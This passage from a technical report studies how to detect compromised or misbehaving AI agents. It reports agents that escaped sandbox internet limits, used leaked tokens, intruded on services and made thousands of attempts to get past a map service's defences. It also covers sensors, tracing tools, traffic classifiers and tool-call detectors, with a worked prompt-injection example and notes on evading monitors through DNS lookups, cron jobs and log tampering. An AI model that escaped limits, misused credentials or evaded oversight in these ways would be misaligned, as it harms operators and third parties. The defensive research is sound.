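CyberScoop's *OpenAI* article on the report emphasises that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the intrusion. An agent first tried to get around the internet restrictions on 8 May, when OpenAI accidentally gave it a task it could not complete offline. That attempt failed, but other agents had succeeded by 26 May.

An internal OpenAI team saw unauthorised internet access almost immediately after 26 May, but the decision to stop the agents came much later. OpenAI took the package service offline 40 days after 26 May, and the alert that led it to stop ExploitGym came after 54 days.

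Other agents could access the web through a gateway that OpenAI controlled. On 26 May, some of them found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and used these tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting this to the July intrusion. Hugging Face would have looked like a normal destination in network monitoring, so a defender would have had to check whose tokens the agents were using.

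Agents can also cause trouble for another company without breaking in. *Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior* (Amir, 2026) reports that agents being tested by the Chinese company Tencent tried more than 2,600 times in 11 days to get past the defences of Alibaba's map service. The agents wanted to find out which gate people use at a zoo. Researchers hid a message for them to find, and the agents replied, which is good evidence that language models, not just ordinary scraping scripts, were reading the pages.

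The attempts averaged about 236 a day, or one every six minutes. If each attempt took one connection, a day's attempts would add fewer connections than three average sessions in Li and colleagues' collection. An alarm on total traffic would be unlikely to catch them. The agents' owner could instead count refused requests to each destination across all sessions. A few refusals are normal, but hundreds a day from one map service would stand out.

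Some public warnings include no account of how a case was detected. *China sounds alarm over AI 'skills' that evade guard rails* (Chang, 2026), a South China Morning Post article from June, reported a warning from CNCERT, China's cybersecurity response centre, that malicious skills could trick users into running mining software and could expose sensitive data. The warning gives defenders another reason to look for miners on machines that run agents. It can't be used to estimate a detection delay, because that requires at least one victim with a known start date and a known first signal.

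### Detection delays compared

A single figure for delay can be misleading. For the break-in at OpenAI's package service, the delay was one day if it ends with the first alert, but nine days if it ends when OpenAI took the service offline. The table gives both figures where the dates allow. These delays are probably shorter than usual, because agents that nobody has caught yet don't appear in any of these accounts.

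| Case | First signal | Who saw it | Delay from start to notice | What was lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, 2025 or earlier | Firewall alerts for mining-like traffic and internal probes | Alibaba Cloud's firewall, then the training team | Unknown; the violations recurred over several training runs | GPU time, in an amount the team has not published |
| OpenAI, internet access in May 2026 | Direct observation of messages and unauthorised access | An internal OpenAI team | Very short; 40 days until OpenAI took the package service offline | Isolation of the sandboxes |
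| OpenAI, package service in June 2026 | Port-sweep alert | OpenAI's monitoring tool and responders | 1 day; 9 days until OpenAI took the service offline | Administrator control of the service, then its availability |
| OpenAI, renewed access in July 2026 | Alert for unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI's monitoring tool | 11 days; 12 days until OpenAI connected it with Hugging Face | Control of internal servers and credentials, and the intrusion at Hugging Face |
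| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Several weak signals that a language model correlated | Hugging Face's detection system | About 2 to 5 days after entry | Credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories |
| Tencent, 2026 | Not established | Not established | Unknown; the attempts continued for 11 days | No confirmed loss; more than 2,600 unwanted attempts on Alibaba's map service |

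## Where should the sensors sit, and how is a connection traced to an agent's action?

The firewall alerts during ROME's training pointed to servers, so the team had to match the alerts with its own logs to find the agents responsible. Sensors outside an agent's machine are hard for an intruder to tamper with, but they record little about why a connection was opened. Sensors on the machine can record which command opened it, but an intruder who controls the machine can switch them off. A defender therefore needs both kinds of sensor and a way to match their records.

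### Measuring points from the outside in

| Measuring point | What it records | How fast | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud flow log | Addresses, ports, bytes, times, accepted or rejected | Minutes | Process, site name, content, some DNS lookups | No load on the machine; charges rise with log volume |
| Firewall | Connections it allows or blocks, and the rule that applied | Usually seconds | Process; traffic that takes another route | Equipment or service fees, upkeep of rules |
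| DNS resolver | Names that each machine looks up | At the lookup | Connections to numeric addresses; lookups through another resolver | Little beyond storage |
| Forward proxy | Site names, and full requests if it decrypts | At the request | Process; traffic that bypasses it | Processing, certificates, loss of privacy |
| Kernel probes (eBPF) | Process starts, file access, connections, decrypted model traffic | Milliseconds | Other machines; virtual machines with their own kernel | Up to 8% longer runs in two studies |
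| cgroup counters | Processor time, memory and process count per group | Typically every second | Destination and purpose | Close to none |
| GPU telemetry | Utilisation, power and memory per card | Typically every second | Purpose of the work | Close to none |
| Token billing | Tokens and cost per key or request | Per request in an agent's telemetry, later in a bill | Anything that doesn't call the model | Usually part of the service |

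Flow logs typically arrive minutes after the traffic they record. On AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, each record summarises one flow over a window of ten minutes by default, or one minute if the customer chooses, according to AWS's *Flow log records*. An answer on AWS re:Post, the company's help forum, gives typical delivery times of another five minutes to AWS's log service and ten to its file storage, but no official figure. A thief could copy the 5 GB database from the earlier example in about seven minutes, so the copying might finish before any flow record of it arrived.

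AWS doesn't charge extra for the one-minute window itself, according to its *Amazon VPC Flow Logs Now Support 1-minute Aggregation Intervals* (2020). But SigNoz, a monitoring company, points out that the shorter window significantly increases the volume of records and therefore the cost. A continuously active, hour-long connection would produce about 60 records instead of 6.

AWS's *Flow log limitations* lists queries to Amazon's DNS server among the traffic that flow logs omit. An attacker could therefore hide stolen data in the names of DNS lookups without creating a flow record, and only a log of the lookups would reveal it.

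A DNS log also supplies the site names that flow records lack, but the match between name and address has to be saved. Canale and Soulis tried to identify model providers from a Windows computer's cache of recent DNS lookups. They kept twelve connections to four providers open for six minutes. After 295 seconds they could no longer identify the provider for any connection, because the cached lookups had expired while the connections were still open. A log that keeps every DNS answer with its time avoids this problem.

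A forward proxy, which passes on requests from many machines, records only what programs send through it. Levine, Lejeail and Mooney report in *What we learned about AI agent security by monitoring our agents* that the monitoring company Datadog found agents contacting providers such as OpenAI directly instead of through the company's AI gateway. Even when traffic passes through the proxy, Encrypted Client Hello, a newer addition to TLS, can hide the site name. The DNS lookup or the server's address may still reveal it.

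Resource counters add little overhead, but each measures only the total for a group of processes. If ten sessions share a container, a rise in its processor use could come from any of them. An operator who gives each session its own container, or each tool call its own cgroup, can tell from the counter alone which session or call caused the load.

### Tracing a blocked connection

Suppose an operator asks an agent to download and build a program written in C. The project's instructions refer the agent to a web page containing a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) staged a similar attack in *AgentSight*. In the version here, a firewall blocks the connection, and the times are invented.

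| Time | Event | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07.310 | Tool call 12 fetches the web page, whose hidden text names collect.example | Agent's log |
| 14:02:12.480 | The model's reply requests tool call 13, a shell command containing collect.example | Agent's log |
| 14:02:12.530 | The agent's framework starts a shell, process 5120 | Kernel |
| 14:02:12.610 | Process 5127, a child of 5120, opens the list of user accounts | Kernel |
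| 14:02:12.640 | The sandbox looks up collect.example and receives the address 203.0.113.50 | DNS resolver |
| 14:02:12.655 | Process 5127 tries to connect to 203.0.113.50 from local port 48212 | Kernel |
| 14:02:12.656 | The firewall blocks a connection from 10.0.4.17, port 48212 | Firewall |

The alarm contains only the last row, so the defender works backwards. The address 10.0.4.17 identifies the sandbox. The kernel's records show that process 5127 was using port 48212 in that sandbox at that moment. The time matters because port numbers are soon reused. If many sandboxes share a gateway that replaces their addresses with its own, the defender also needs the gateway's record of which sandbox had which port.

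The kernel recorded that shell 5120 started process 5127. The framework had started that shell 50 milliseconds after the model requested tool call 13. Process numbers are reused, so a reliable match includes each process's start time. The agent's log then gives the session and the full command.

Identifying the text that prompted the command is less certain, because the model's input included the whole conversation. The name collect.example appears in the result of tool call 12 and nowhere earlier, so the web page is the likely source. Searching for the name would fail if the page had contained instructions to assemble it from several pieces.

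The firewall blocked the connection before it opened, so the file never left. The defender therefore has no transfer to examine and has to use the file the command read to infer what that command would have sent.

With only a cloud flow log, the defender would probably have received the record after 14:08. AWS says the log's timestamps can be up to 60 seconds late, and an agent can run many commands in that time. The port number could still identify the process, but only if a sensor on the machine had recorded which process was using that port.

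### Identifiers that replace guesses about timing

Some agents can label their own work, so a defender doesn't have to rely on matching timestamps. Anthropic's *Monitoring* explains how Claude Code exports usage, cost and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for such records. Claude Code's traces place each model request and tool call under the interaction that caused it and include a session identifier. The work of a subagent, a second agent that the first one starts, appears under the tool call that started it. Tracing is still in beta.

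According to the user notes *The New Claude Code Monitoring*, each shell process that Claude Code starts also receives a trace identifier in an environment variable. Programs normally pass these variables to the processes they start, so a sensor that reads them could connect process 5127 to tool call 13 directly. But a malicious script can delete the variable, so a missing identifier doesn't prove that a process is unrelated to the agent.

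Tracing a connection to an agent's action requires recording more than the tool calls. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) recommends recording which tool the agent chose, the arguments and their sources, the result, and what later used that result. Without a record of what used the result, a log could contain both a web page the agent read and a command it later ran, but no link between them.

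Sometimes an agent makes a connection before the model has replied. Levine and colleagues describe how Datadog's researchers reproduced a malicious Claude Code skill that ran a command to read a GitHub access token and send it to the attacker. The command ran while Claude Code was preparing the skill's text for the model, so the token had already been sent when the model refused to run the skill. A sensor that tried to trace the connection to a model reply would have found no reply or matched the connection to an unrelated earlier reply.

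Other services' logs can also show the wrong requester. If an agent uses a developer's access token, the receiving service records the developer's name for both the agent's requests and the developer's own. Levine and colleagues recommend recording three identities: the person or service that started the work, the agent that requested the action, and the account that the receiving service accepted.

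### AgentSight

AgentSight is an open-source program that makes most of these connections automatically. It uses eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel, to collect two streams of events.

One stream contains the agent's conversation with its model. Programs usually pass outgoing text to a shared encryption library and get decrypted replies back from it. AgentSight attaches probes to the library's send and receive functions, so it can copy prompts and replies without a decrypting gateway. An operator may have to adjust the probes for agents that use a different library.

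The other stream comes from the kernel and includes process starts, file openings and connections. A filter keeps only events from the agent and its descendants. AgentSight then uses three signals to link each event to a model reply:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Timing:** the event occurs shortly after the reply, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a filename, web address or command in the reply also appears in the event.

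In the example, the start of shell 5120 would match on ancestry, timing and arguments, since it came 50 milliseconds after the reply and its command contains collect.example. The connection came 175 milliseconds after the reply and would match only on ancestry and timing, because the kernel records the numeric address while the reply contains the hostname. If a long build contacted a server after ten minutes, the connection would fall outside the time window. Ancestry would still tie it to the agent, but AgentSight would need matching arguments to find the right reply.

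Finally, a second language model reviews the linked events as a security analyst would and gives a confidence score. Zheng and colleagues tried AgentSight on three cases. In their version of the web-page attack, it merged 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task. In another case, AgentSight detected a loop in which a research agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments. In the third, six coding agents worked on one project, and a trace of 3,153 events showed that they sometimes delayed each other by locking files.

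These cases show that the links can be made, but not how often AgentSight would be right. The team tested only one attack, which it built itself, and reported no false-positive rate. The second model also reads text that an attacker may have written, so hidden instructions could mislead it as they misled the agent. Because AgentSight copies decrypted conversations, it raises the same privacy concerns as a decrypting gateway.

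### Actions that outlast the agent

AgentSight's filter can miss a delayed attack. Suppose a compromised agent writes a script and adds it to cron, the Linux program that runs commands on a schedule. An hour later, cron starts the script, which opens a connection to the attacker. AgentSight ignores the new process because it descends from cron, and the model reply that led to the script is far outside the time window.

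*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces connections to prompts by labeling processes and files. It gives each new prompt a number. Processes started in response inherit the number and mark any file they write with it, and a process that later opens or runs the file takes on the same number. When cron runs a script that one of these processes wrote, the script's connection carries the number of the original prompt.

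When the team tested this attack, AgentLoupe followed the label from the request to the connection made an hour later. It also handled an attack in which one session wrote a malicious instruction into a project file and another session carried it out. Bao and colleagues did not run AgentSight on these two attacks, but its design would make both difficult for it to handle.

Labels can spread too far. If an agent edits a file that many programs read, all of those programs could be linked to a single prompt. AgentLoupe limits this by starting a new label at each new prompt and recording a link to the old one. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how many false links remain or how many true links the system misses.

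The extra tracking makes agents somewhat slower. The table gives the added running time for similar tasks with Claude Code.

| Task | AgentSight, tested by its own team | AgentSight, tested by Bao and colleagues | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 3.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 4.9% | 2.5% | 8.0% |
| Compiling code | 0.4% | 1.7% | 7.7% |

These averages come from only three runs per task in the first column and five in the others. An agent's running time can vary by far more than these figures even without monitoring, so small differences between them may be due to chance. In both studies, the overhead seems to be below about 10%.

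### Agents that nobody registered

None of this helps with an agent that the defender doesn't know about. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector, their program for finding unapproved agents on company Windows computers. It is designed to scan once an hour. Each scan combines the list of running processes, open connections, recent DNS lookups, settings, installed software and traces of past use. It doesn't read prompts or the contents of files.

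Its main rule for home-made agents matches any process that is connected to a model service and has a shell among its children or grandchildren. The destination distinguishes an agent from a similar program that connects to, say, a package index.

Canale and Soulis suggest a rule that would run continuously and detect a model-address lookup followed by a shell start. Sysmon, a Microsoft logging tool, can record both events along with the process responsible. The rule should catch agents that start and finish between hourly scans, but they did not test it.

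The tests of the hourly detector were repeated five times. With ordinary user rights, it found all 12 synthetic agents in most runs and flagged none of the nine harmless workloads. Two simpler rules that ignored the destination each flagged four of the harmless workloads, and one missed three agents while the other missed two.

Canale and Soulis acknowledge that this result overstates how well the detector works. They had corrected the detector after seeing earlier results from the same tests, and they ran each scan seconds after an agent started. When they scanned one intermittent agent at 40 random moments, they found it 15 times. A scan took about 0.15 seconds, so an operator could scan more often than once an hour.

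The detector missed an agent running in WSL 2, the Linux virtual machine built into Windows, because the host's process and connection tables don't include what runs inside it. Other virtual machines cause the same problem, and an agent in a remote cloud doesn't run on the computer. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds and one that reached its model through an unlisted relay.

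Linux containers share the host's kernel, so one set of probes on the host can cover all of them. Some operators instead run their agents in virtual machines for safety. Each virtual machine has its own kernel and needs its own probes. Without them, the defender has to rely on network measurements and the machine's total resource use.

### What cloud providers detect

Cloud providers can observe some things that a customer's machine cannot, such as a thief using a stolen key from elsewhere. Amazon's threat-detection service, GuardDuty, analyses flow logs, DNS logs and CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS services. LogForge's *AWS GuardDuty* lists cryptocurrency mining among the threats that GuardDuty reports for virtual machines. AWS says GuardDuty also monitors activity in running containers.

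In July 2026, Classmethod's *[Update] GuardDuty AI Protection, which enables threat detection for AI-related services* (2026) described a new option, then in preview, for customers who use models through AWS. AWS's *GuardDuty AI Protection finding types* defines the three kinds of alert the option can produce.

| Alert | What triggers it |
|---|---|
| Anomalous model invocation | An account identity calls a model in an unusual way, for example from a new address, with new software or using a model it has never used |
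| Cost harvesting | Input or output tokens far exceed the identity's usual volume, and other signals are unusual too |
| Direct prompt injection | A separate AWS filter, which the customer must set up, detects an attack in a prompt with high confidence |

The first two should be good at detecting stolen keys, because a thief is likely to connect from a new address. They are less suited to detecting a compromised agent. An agent hijacked by a poisoned web page still calls the same model from the same address with the same key, and its token use might not change much.

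Each alert shows the identity that called the model, but not the session or tool call. If 50 agents share one identity, the defender still has to find out which agent made the call, so it helps to give each agent its own identity. AWS rates all three alerts as low severity by default, so a team that reads only severe alerts would miss them.

AWS has added tools closer to the agent. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), its agent platform can check every call to a tool, agent or model through its gateway in real time, as well as the output of each authorised action. Another preview feature uses AI to investigate GuardDuty's alerts by examining related activity from the previous 90 days, according to AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty AI-powered investigations accelerate threat response (Preview)* (2026). This could help with attacks that unfold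 over several weeks.

Microsoft's endpoint security product instead looks for agents on employees' computers. Canale and Soulis report that it recognises named products by their running processes and identifies each agent by user, device and type. A home-made script isn't one of those products, so this method would not find it.

These services work best alongside sensors on the machine. Elastic recommends combining the machine's log of which process read a credential with CloudTrail and the audit log from Kubernetes, the software that manages groups of containers. Investigators can then use the machine's log to find the theft and the other two to find where the thief used the credential.

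### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An agent can usually change any file its user can, which may include its own session log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who compromises an agent could erase the evidence, and notes that NIST, the American standards institute, has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

The most practical protection is to send each record immediately to another machine, where the agent's machine can add records but not edit or delete them. An intruder can then stop new records but can't remove those already sent. The agent's cloud account must also lack permission to delete the record store or turn off flow logging, because otherwise a single valid command could do either.

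A hash chain makes changes to the stored log easier to detect. Each record includes a hash of the one before, so if someone edits record 40, its hash no longer matches the value in record 41. An intruder who can rewrite the whole log could recalculate every later hash or cut off the end, so the defender needs to keep a recent hash somewhere else. An intact chain proves that nobody has changed the records since the agent wrote them, but not that they were true to begin with.

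A sensor that stops reporting should also trigger an alarm. Agent Detector writes a summary after every scan, and Canale and Soulis suggest treating a gap of more than a day as suspicious. They also advise accepting summaries only from the computer's system account, because any program the user runs could write a false one under the detector's name.

Complete logs can expose secrets. Detection.FYI, a catalogue of detection rules, notes that logs from Amazon's agent platform record users' prompts, including any passwords or keys in them. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) suggests storing hashes of a tool's inputs and outputs instead of the text. This protects secrets and still lets an investigator confirm that a known file or command was involved. But in the worked example, the investigator didn't know in advance which text to look for, and found the web page by searching earlier results for collect.example.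 That search would have been impossible with hashes alone, so an operator may prefer to keep the full text for a limited time, encrypted and accessible to only a few people.

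## How well can traffic analysis tell a malicious session from a normal one?

An operator can record the size, direction and timing of packets without decrypting traffic or keeping the text of tool calls. A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones, can look for patterns in these measurements. When Li and colleagues tested such classifiers on their ANT dataset, the best caught most of the malicious sessions, and the weakest was no more accurate than a program that calls every session harmless.

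### What a classifier can use

An agent sends its conversation to the model in a run of large packets, and the reply usually comes back as a stream of small ones. A software package download starts with a short request, followed by a long run of incoming packets. An agent probing a website for weaknesses makes many short exchanges in quick succession.

Li and colleagues tested 13 published methods. Five classify each flow separately and then combine the results to classify the session. The simplest, FlowLens, describes a flow by its packet count, total bytes, duration and the median gap between packets. The other four use neural networks to extract finer detail from the packets.

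To classify a session, three of the five methods take a majority vote among its flows, and the other two average the flows' scores. An average ANT session has 89 flows. If one of them carried stolen data and the classifier judged every flow correctly, a majority vote would still label the session harmless, by 88 to 1.

The other eight methods process all of a session's packets in order. Researchers developed them to identify which website a person is visiting over an encrypted connection. Deep Fingerprinting, for example, marks each packet as outgoing or incoming, and its neural network detects recurring patterns in that sequence. It ignores packet sizes and times, although a large upload still appears as a long run of outgoing packets. Tik-Tok, a related method, also uses packet times.

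### Results on the ANT dataset

The test set contained 189 benign and 20 malicious sessions. Li and colleagues hid the IP addresses so a classifier could not succeed by memorising their testbed's servers. They measured recall, the share of malicious sessions a method flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of benign sessions it flags.

All 13 methods were more than 90% accurate, but a program that always answered "benign" would have been 90.4% accurate, because 189 of the 209 sessions were benign. A method called AWF had the same accuracy. It detected three of the 20 malicious sessions and raised three false alarms.

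The table converts the published percentages into numbers of sessions. For some methods, the accuracy narrows the other two counts only to a range.

| Method | What it judges | Errors in 209 sessions | Malicious sessions caught, out of 20 | False alarms, out of 189 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "benign" | Nothing | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| AWF | Whole session | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| FlowLens | Single flows | 16 | 4 | 0 |
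| YaTC | Single flows | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| NetMamba | Single flows | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| TFusion | Single flows | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| TrafficFormer | Single flows | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Var-CNN | Whole session | 12 | 8–9 | 0–1 |
| NetCLR | Whole session | 10 | 10–20 | 0–10 |
| BAPM | Whole session | 9 | 11–20 | 0–9 |
| TMWF | Whole session | 8 | 12–20 | 0–8 |
| ARES | Whole session | 6 | 14–20 | 0–6 |
| Deep Fingerprinting | Whole session | 5 | 17 | 2 |
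| Tik-Tok | Whole session | 4 | 16–20 | 0–4 |

Seven methods caught fewer than half of the malicious sessions. Deep Fingerprinting had a recall of 85% and a false-positive rate of 1.1%, and Tik-Tok made one fewer error.

In each malicious session, the agent attacked OWASP Juice Shop (a deliberately vulnerable web application), wrote attack code, or tried to break out of a restricted Python sandbox. YaTC, NetMamba, TFusion and TrafficFormer caught nearly all the web attacks and none of the other malicious sessions. TFusion and TrafficFormer each caught six sessions, so the test set probably held about six web attacks and 14 malicious sessions of the other two kinds. The recall of these four methods therefore depends mostly on the share of web attacks in the test set, and would have been close to 100% on web attacks alone.

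Web attacks are easy to spot because the attack consists of network activity, such as scanning pages and sending database commands through a login form. When an agent writes malicious code, its traffic is mostly ordinary exchanges with the model, and only the encrypted text is harmful. Li and colleagues say such sessions differ from normal coding mainly in their repeated attempts to get around restrictions, extra model calls and changes of strategy. These signs are spread over many flows, which would explain why Tik-Tok, NetCLR, ARES and BAPM, which read the whole session, did fairly well on all three kinds. Reading the whole session isn't enough by itself, though, since AWF also does so and had the lowest recall.

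### The margin of error

Twenty malicious sessions are too few to measure recall precisely. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% range of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the measured share, $n$ the number of sessions and $z = 1.96$. For Deep Fingerprinting's 17 out of 20, the range is 64% to 95%. Its two false alarms in 189 sessions give a false-positive rate between 0.3% and 3.8%. The methods with no false alarms could still have a true rate of up to 2%.

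FlowLens, with four out of 20, has a range of 8% to 42%. This is entirely below Deep Fingerprinting's range, so the difference between the two is probably real. Tik-Tok made one fewer error than Deep Fingerprinting, which could easily be due to chance.

These ranges reflect only the random choice of test sessions. Li and colleagues split the sessions at random within each task, so the classifiers had already trained on other sessions of all 20 tasks. The results show how well the classifiers recognise another run of a familiar kind of misuse, and they could do much worse on a new kind.

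### How far the results apply to compromised agents

In ANT's malicious sessions, the operator asked for something harmful from the start, and the agent did it. None of the sessions included a cryptocurrency miner, a theft of the operator's files or an agent hijacked by a poisoned web page. A hijacked session might be normal for half an hour and then contain one unwanted upload, which leaves much less malicious traffic to detect than a session spent attacking a website.

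The classifier could also miss the upload if it comes late in the session. Deep Fingerprinting and Tik-Tok cut each session to 5,000 packets. Packets on the internet are usually at most about 1,500 bytes, so an average 33 MB session has at least 22,000. If the first 5,000 are kept, as is normal, the classifier's input would include no packets from a theft in the second half of such a session.

Hiding destination addresses makes sense in a benchmark, but it removes one of a defender's best clues. Addresses could have exposed the weather skill's theft, and they distinguished agents from their twins in the tests by Canale and Soulis. A defender who also uses them should therefore detect theft better than ANT's results suggest. Addresses would help much less with an agent that writes malicious code, because it connects to the same model provider as a normal agent.

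Another way to find a hijacked agent would be to infer from its traffic what it is doing and compare that with its assigned task. ANT includes a test of the first step, in which the 13 methods sorted sessions into five kinds of work. The best method, NetMamba, was right 72.7% of the time, while always guessing the most common kind would have scored 34.4%. Traffic clearly contains information about the task, but with NetMamba, more than a quarter of sessions would appear to be doing the wrong kind of work.

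Recognising single steps is harder. Li and colleagues sorted the steps into 47 groups, such as searching or writing code, and the eight whole-session methods each put between 35.5% and 46.2% of steps in the right group. Most of the correct answers were for common steps. The steps that would interest a defender most were rare. The test set of about 2,100 steps had only 16 examples of data extraction and 10 of trying out credentials.

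### Recognising the agent, and the cost to privacy

Traffic analysis is better at identifying which agent someone is using. AgentPrint, the method in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, records traffic between a user's browser and agents hosted online. It divides the traffic into short time slices, counts the packets and bytes in each, and passes the counts to a neural network.

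AgentPrint identified which of 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of positive answers that are correct:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

All the traffic in that test came from the 50 known agents. When the researchers added agents that AgentPrint had not trained on, the median score stayed above 0.80. A company could use a method like this to find unapproved agents. It would be little help in detecting an approved agent that has been compromised, because the fingerprint would still identify it as the approved agent.

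The same fingerprints can help reveal a user's occupation. The researchers simulated 3,306 people in occupations that use language models heavily and tried to infer each person's occupation from the agents they used. AgentPrint's top three predictions, out of 12 occupational categories, included the correct one 73.9% of the time. The figure was 69.1% for 49 real participants, based on which agents they preferred. Choosing three different categories at random would include the correct one 25% of the time.

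Repeated use of a medical-diagnosis agent could likewise suggest that an employee is ill. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) considers an eavesdropper who uses encrypted traffic to infer the model, the category of a prompt or the task that several agents are working on together. A company that stores packet records to catch compromised agents would hold the same kind of data, but it could delete the records once the classifier has labeled them.

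### Detectors that read tool calls

A classifier that reads tool calls can use the commands and data that encryption hides from a packet sensor. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) measured how much this text improves detection. Its main dataset, RAS-Eval, had 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had changed the arguments of a tool call, the tool's response or both.

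Zavrak represented each session as a network of tool calls, with links between consecutive calls and between calls that passed data to each other. One version of the detector received only metadata: the tool's name, the length of its response and a short code computed from its arguments. The other received the arguments and responses, converted into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.

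The study measures each detector by AUROC, the probability that it gives a random attacked session a higher score than a random normal one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The same neural network scored 0.640 with metadata and 0.917 with the text. XGBoost, a much simpler method that combines many decision trees, scored highest at 0.975. It caught 92.7% of the attacks and flagged 7.1% of the normal sessions.

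Even with access to the text, some attacks were hard to find. In one run, the neural network caught 86.9% of the sessions with changed arguments and responses, but only 36.8% of those with changed arguments alone. Replacing one file name with another barely alters the text, although the new file may be the one the attacker wants.

The normal sessions came from eight language models, while all the attacked ones came from a single model. Zavrak acknowledges that the detector may have partly learned that model's writing style. On ATBench, a second dataset with about equal numbers of safe and unsafe sessions, the best AUROC was only 0.784.

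*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) learns rules from normal sessions alone. One of its two test agents helped patients find the right clinic. The agent normally looked up a list of symptoms, asked for a suitable department and then fetched that department's checklist. TraceAegis learns this order from a gateway's records and splits each session into short chains of calls. A language model then summarises similar chains into rules, such as one that sends patients with knee or arm pain to orthopaedics. TraceAegis flags a new session if it contains an unfamiliar chain or if the language model finds that it breaks a rule.

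The second agent handled a company's purchasing requests. For each agent, the researchers produced 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal sessions. Half of the abnormal sessions contained new sequences of calls, and the other half followed a familiar sequence but with the wrong content, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry.

| With GPT-OSS-120B as the language model | Clinic agent | Purchasing agent |
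|---|---|---|
| Recall with TraceAegis | 97.0% | 93.3% |
| Recall of the language model without TraceAegis | 77.7% | 49.0% |
| Precision with TraceAegis | 92.7% | 94.0% |
| False-positive rate with TraceAegis, calculated from the published scores | About 8% | About 6% |

For the purchasing agent, TraceAegis caught all 150 new sequences and 130 of the 150 familiar ones. With the smaller model Gemma-3-27B, it caught only 64 of the familiar ones, so the accuracy of its second check depends on the model that runs it.

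TraceAegis also monitored an agent that a technology company used to look for software vulnerabilities while the company's own testers attacked the agent, and it detected 132 of 140 manipulated sequences. One attack turned a web address into a script that opened an outside connection, which is closer to a real hijacking than anything in ANT. The paper reports no false-positive rate for this test.

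### Unfamiliar tasks and tools

Zavrak's most useful result for judging ANT is that detectors scored lower on tasks that were new to them. With a random split, like the one Li and colleagues used, the metadata detector had an AUROC of 0.898. The score fell to 0.640 when all the test tasks were new, apparently because the detector had learned which tools belonged to which task instead of what an attack looked like. When detection used the text of the calls, the drop was smaller, from 0.992 to 0.891.

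Packet sizes and timings are also metadata, and ANT's classifiers could have learned the traffic patterns of particular tasks in the same way. There is good reason to expect a drop, though it could be larger or smaller than Zavrak's. Researchers could measure it by leaving one kind of misuse out of ANT's training set, then testing the classifiers on it.

TraceAegis has a more obvious problem with new tasks, because it treats any unfamiliar chain of calls as abnormal. That suits a clinic agent with a fixed routine, but a coding agent can solve the same problem differently each time, so TraceAegis would probably flag many of its normal sessions. The published tests don't include new legitimate tasks.

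New tools and new attacks also cause problems for detectors. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) trained several detectors on AgentDrift, a collection of artificial sessions, and tested them under changed conditions. New tasks hurt performance only slightly as long as the tools were familiar. When fewer than about half of the calls went to familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed. Unfamiliar tools may also explain part of Zavrak's drop, since the tasks in RAS-Eval use different sets of tools.

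Abbasi and colleagues then tested the detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real models. All scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these detectors had scored 0.996 when it was both trained and tested on AgentDojo, where fixed phrases in the attacks make them easier to detect.

AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither collection, did much better, with an AUROC of 0.930. It gives a language model the user's original request and every step so far, and has it judge whether the newest step serves a purpose the user never asked for. This test is general, so it doesn't depend on a list of known tools. However, it needs the user's request, which is more private than anything the other detectors read.

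### What access each method needs

The scores in the table come from different datasets and kinds of attack, so they can't be used to rank the methods. They do show what a defender might gain from more access.

| Evidence | Access needed | Familiar tasks | New tasks or data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packet directions (Deep Fingerprinting) | Every packet, sorted by session | 85% recall, 1.1% false positives | Not tested |
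| Tool names and response lengths (Zavrak) | Gateway records without the text | AUROC 0.898 | AUROC 0.640 |
| Full tool calls (Zavrak) | Gateway records with arguments and responses | AUROC 0.992 | AUROC 0.891 |
| Full tool calls checked against rules (TraceAegis) | The same, plus a stock of normal sessions | 93–97% recall, about 6–8% false positives | Not tested |
| User's request and tool calls (AlignmentCheck) | The agent's own log, or a gateway that also sees the request | No training needed | AUROC 0.930 |

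The packet methods need more than a cloud flow log, which leaves out packet order. A defender with only such a log would have roughly the information that FlowLens uses, and FlowLens caught four of the 20 malicious sessions. The whole-session methods also need packets grouped by session. Li and colleagues gave each session its own virtual network, and an operator running several agents on one machine would have to separate their traffic in a similar way.

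Zavrak's detector and TraceAegis both judge a session from its finished record, so they can help an investigator find a theft but, in this form, can't stop one. They also miss what a background script sends. A defender who also has packet records could look for sessions whose traffic continues after the last tool call.

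## How should alarm thresholds be set?

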